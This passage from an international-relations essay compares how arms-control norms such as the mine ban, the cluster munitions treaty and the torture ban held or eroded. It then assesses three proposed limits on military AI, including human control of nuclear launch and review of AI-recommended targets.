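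States can easily keep a limit on a weapon that is of little use or has a substitute. Armies that gave up blinding lasers, for example, could use ordinary ones instead. An armed rival makes a forbidden weapon more valuable, so military need and the presence of a rival are hard to separate. Finland and Poland gave up mines when an invasion seemed unlikely, and wanted them back after Russia invaded Ukraine. If a limit has held for twenty years without putting its members at a disadvantage, that may therefore be weak evidence that it would hold in a war.

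An explanation based on need can easily become circular, since a state that leaves a treaty will say that it needed the weapon. A safer test of need is something observable beforehand, such as a long border with a country that has just invaded a neighbour. Even then, need does not decide everything, since Lebanon joined the mine treaty soon after a war with Israel.

### Sponsors, excuses and distance

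A norm can survive a leading state's refusal only if someone hosts the talks, pays for monitoring and objects to breaches. Canada and Norway did much of this on mines, but no government did so for long on drones. The mine treaty's sponsors wrote it without the United States but could not keep members that feared for their security from leaving.

A leading state that openly attacks a rule should do more damage than one that denies breaking it, because others can repeat the attack, but the cases do not fit this expectation well. In Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), Carpenter highlights McKeown's comparison of the Bush administration with the landmine campaigners. The campaigners had turned a military question into a humanitarian one, and the administration did the reverse with torture. Yet the United States denied torturing, and most governments went on defending the torture ban. It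 openly rejected the mine ban, and most members of the treaty kept to it. It also kept its early drone strikes officially secret, and the secrecy helped the practice gain acceptance.

Governments close to the leader may pick up its habits or fear losing its goodwill. That may be what happened to the CIA's autocratic partners, though not to its democratic ones. Some allies also fought alongside American forces in Afghanistan under their own rules. Schmidt and Sikkink report that the Netherlands, Britain, Canada and Denmark signed agreements with the Afghan government that gave them and the Red Cross access to prisoners they handed over. The Dutch also took custody of prisoners whom Australian troops had captured, so that the Dutch agreement would cover them.

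### Which conditions separate the cases

The table splits three of the cases in two, because governments facing the same American refusal behaved differently. The entries are rough judgements.

| Condition | Torture: democratic partners | Mines: members that stayed | Cluster munitions: members' own use | Torture: autocratic partners | Mines: the five that left | Cluster munitions: helping users | Targeted killing abroad |
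|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Held at home | Held | Held | Weakened | Abandoned | Bent | Weakened |
| Clear line | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Visible breaches | Late | Yes | Yes | Late | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Legal penalties | Yes | Often | Often | No | Until they left | Doubtful | Rarely |
| Little military need | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No |
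| Willing sponsors | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | In words | No |
| Leader denied or excused its conduct | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | At first |
| Distance from the leader's operations | No | Mostly | Mixed | No | Mostly | No | Mixed |
| No armed rival next door | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mixed | No | Yes | Mixed |

Legal penalties and military need best distinguish the cases where the limit held from those where it gave way. It held where officials could expect a penalty and their government had no pressing need for what was forbidden, and it gave way where either condition was missing. The paired columns give the strongest evidence for this. The CIA's democratic and autocratic partners differed mainly in their courts and voters. The states that left the mine treaty had the same legal obligations as those that stayed, but most of those that stayed had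 no reason to expect a Russian invasion.

A clear rule seems to help a norm survive, but it isn't enough. Neither of the unclear rules held, and two of the clear ones also failed. The pattern is much the same for rules whose breaches are visible and for rules with willing sponsors. An armed rival matters mainly because it raises military need, and that need can be another state's, as when Germany, which has no hostile neighbour, wanted Ukraine to have the shells.

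The way the United States refused a norm cannot explain why governments split within a case, because both groups were reacting to the same American conduct. Distance from the United States explains a split only among autocracies. It may still matter for military AI, because allies share software with the United States more closely than they shared prisons.

### How precise and vague norms fail

Panke and Petersohn (2016) argue from six case studies in *Norm challenges and norm death* that a norm's precision matters only once its challengers are stronger than its defenders. A precise norm then breaks if circumstances change, while a vague norm in stable circumstances only shrinks.

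The precision of a weapons treaty seems to affect how its norm fails more than whether it fails. The mine treaty permits no exceptions, so governments that feared Russia had to obey it or leave. The cluster munitions treaty is vague about helping allies, so Germany could let American cluster shells cross its territory and remain a member. Departures from a precise treaty are public and easy to count, but a vague rule can lose most of its force without any state leaving.

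The mine ban has survived, since 162 states still belong to the treaty. Percy and Sandholtz define resilience as a norm's ability to recover or stay viable after a challenge, and think it is easier to see over a long historical period. Taking a long view is reasonable, but it makes their claim hard to test on a limit only a few years old.

Tanisha Fazal and Seva Gunitsky's 2017 essay *How Norms Die*, which shares its title with Kutz's, describes a slow and a fast way for norms to die. In the slow way, small violations at the edges build up because the norm's supporters do not respond strongly. The essay gives Russia's seizure of Crimea, rather than the whole of Ukraine, as a possible example. In the fast way, a practice collapses once powerful states stop regarding it as legitimate, as the slave trade did after Britain turned against it. But Britain was suppressing a practice, and its navy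 could stop the ships of those who continued, so the example does not show that a prohibition would collapse as quickly if a great power rejected it.

### Whether the conditions fit by construction

Eight conditions and seven outcomes leave plenty of room for coincidence. Suppose somebody filled in the table by tossing a coin for each condition in each column. A single condition would match all seven outcomes with a probability of 1/2⁷, or 1 in 128. Three limits held and four did not, so a pair of conditions joined by "and" would match with a probability of (1/4)³ × (3/4)⁴, about 1 in 202. A pair joined by "or" would match about 1 time in 607. There are 8 single conditions and 28 possible pairs, which gives

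8/128 + 28/202 + 28/607 ≈ 0.25.

Chance alone would produce about one perfect match in every four tables. The real risk is higher because anyone who fills in the entries already knows the outcomes.

The match therefore proves little by itself. The evidence for legal penalties is better than the table suggests, because officials gave their reasons in private at the time, so the Irish government's fear of complicity doesn't have to be inferred from the outcome. The evidence on need is weaker, since governments leaving a treaty have an interest in describing themselves as threatened.

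The conditions can also be checked against cases that were not used to choose them. In 1856 the main European powers abolished privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels. The United States refused to join because its small navy relied on such ships. The rule was clear, licences were public, Britain and France backed the ban, and steam warships were making private raiders less useful. The ban held, and in 1898 the United States announced that it would not use privateers in its war with Spain. But Britain, not the United States, was the leading naval power at the time.

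The rule on submarines failed. A 1936 agreement required them to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. The rule was clear and its breaches were visible, but obeying it exposed submarines to attack. Germany abandoned it early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Panke and Petersohn consider the norm dead and Percy and Sandholtz deny that it died, but in either case it did not protect merchant crews in 1942.

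Both examples fit the conditions, but their outcomes were already known when they were chosen. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* calls for research that combines explanations and identifies when norms reach turning points. Limits on military AI will be a fairer test because nobody knows yet whether they will survive.

### What outsiders can see of military AI

Observers often cannot tell from a weapon's appearance how much control a person has over it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. The American company has marketed them as having an operator who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator had to approve each attack. The drones could operate either way, so an army could remove the approval step without buying anything new, and its enemies would not see the change.

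Disputes about whether a drone attacked by itself are hard to settle. Analysts still disagree about whether the Kargu-2 drones in Libya did, and their Turkish manufacturer denies that they did. Wreckage can sometimes help. If a drone had no radio receiver or cable, nobody could have controlled it after launch, although an operator might have chosen its target beforehand.

The pace of attacks gives outsiders an indirect measure of how much human attention each target received. The press reported 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Ten officers reviewing targets around the clock could have spent an average of about 14 minutes on each, and a single officer 86 seconds. The real figures could be higher, since planners probably prepared many targets before the war, but outsiders can't calculate them without knowing how many people reviewed targets.

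Armies could know much more. Software that queues targets for approval can record when an officer opened each one, what information was on the screen and how long the decision took. Few wartime decisions have left such detailed records. National inspectors, parliaments and courts could demand them, as the London court did with the Guantánamo prisoner's files, but enemies and campaigners mostly could not. What domestic institutions can see may therefore matter more for military AI than it did for mines, which outsiders can find in the ground.

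### Three limits on military AI

The main proposals to limit military AI meet the eight conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Human control of nuclear launch | Ban on fully autonomous attacks on people | Rules for AI that advises on targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Clear for the launch decision, unclear for warning systems | Clear in principle, disputed for vehicles with crews and for groups of targets | Unclear, because a person still approves |
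| Visible breaches | No | Rarely | Not from outside, but software can keep records |
| Legal penalties | No treaty, though Congress has made the principle US policy | Only the general law of war | Only the general law of war |
| Little military need | Yes, for now | Yes for most states, no at the front | No |
| Willing sponsors | Yes, including nuclear powers | Many, mostly with small armies | The Netherlands and South Korea, for non-binding texts |
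| Leader denies or excuses its conduct | The United States affirms the limit | It opposes a treaty but claims to apply human judgment | It says that people decide |
| Distance from the leader's operations | Mostly, since each nuclear state commands its own weapons | Mixed, since many states make their own drones or buy them elsewhere | No for NATO, which uses Maven |
| No armed rival | No | No for the main users | No for the main users |

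Human control of nuclear launch meets few of the legal conditions, but it is probably the most secure of the three, because leaders don't want to hand the decision to a machine and rivals gain nothing by copying a state that does. The main danger is that the military need for automation could grow. A government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders has a reason to automate retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to let a small crew in a bunker launch the country's missiles after such an attack. Faster missiles would give governments more reason to automate, and if one did, others might not learn of it until a crisis.

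A ban on fully autonomous attacks on people would start with broad support. Halfway through the November 2026 conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating one.

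If those states wrote a treaty, it would probably resemble the mine ban. Members at peace would keep it because they would give up little, and states facing an armed enemy would stay out or leave. In Panke and Petersohn's terms, it would be a precise rule in rapidly changing circumstances, and its survival would depend on whether its defenders were stronger than its challengers. The defenders would be stronger in number of governments but weaker in size of armies.

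A ban on autonomous weapons would be easier to keep if armies had substitutes for them. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, so a pilot can steer them despite jamming. These drones are only a partial substitute, because the fibre limits their range and can snag, and each drone still needs a pilot. Armies also need autonomy less against individual soldiers than against incoming missiles, which can arrive too fast for a person to react. A ban confined to attacks on people would therefore require armies to give up less than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

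Rules for AI that advises on targets are the most vulnerable, because the software is valuable to any army at war and allies share it with the United States. In *The Politics of International Norms*, Stimmer distinguishes the principle a state appeals to from the conduct it says the principle allows, and argues that agreement on the principle makes the outcome of a dispute more stable. Most governments agree that people should remain responsible for attacks, but that agreement could survive even if people stopped seriously scrutinizing targets. This would be close to Fazal and Gunitsky's slow route, and no government would have to renounce anything.

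A more precise rule could set a minimum review time or a maximum number of targets per officer. Inspectors could check compliance using the software's records, and national law could penalize violations. Commanders would be tempted to break the rule in a hard-fought war, but the breach would be on record. Allies could adopt the rule for their own officers without American agreement, just as the Dutch made their own arrangements for prisoners in Afghanistan without it.
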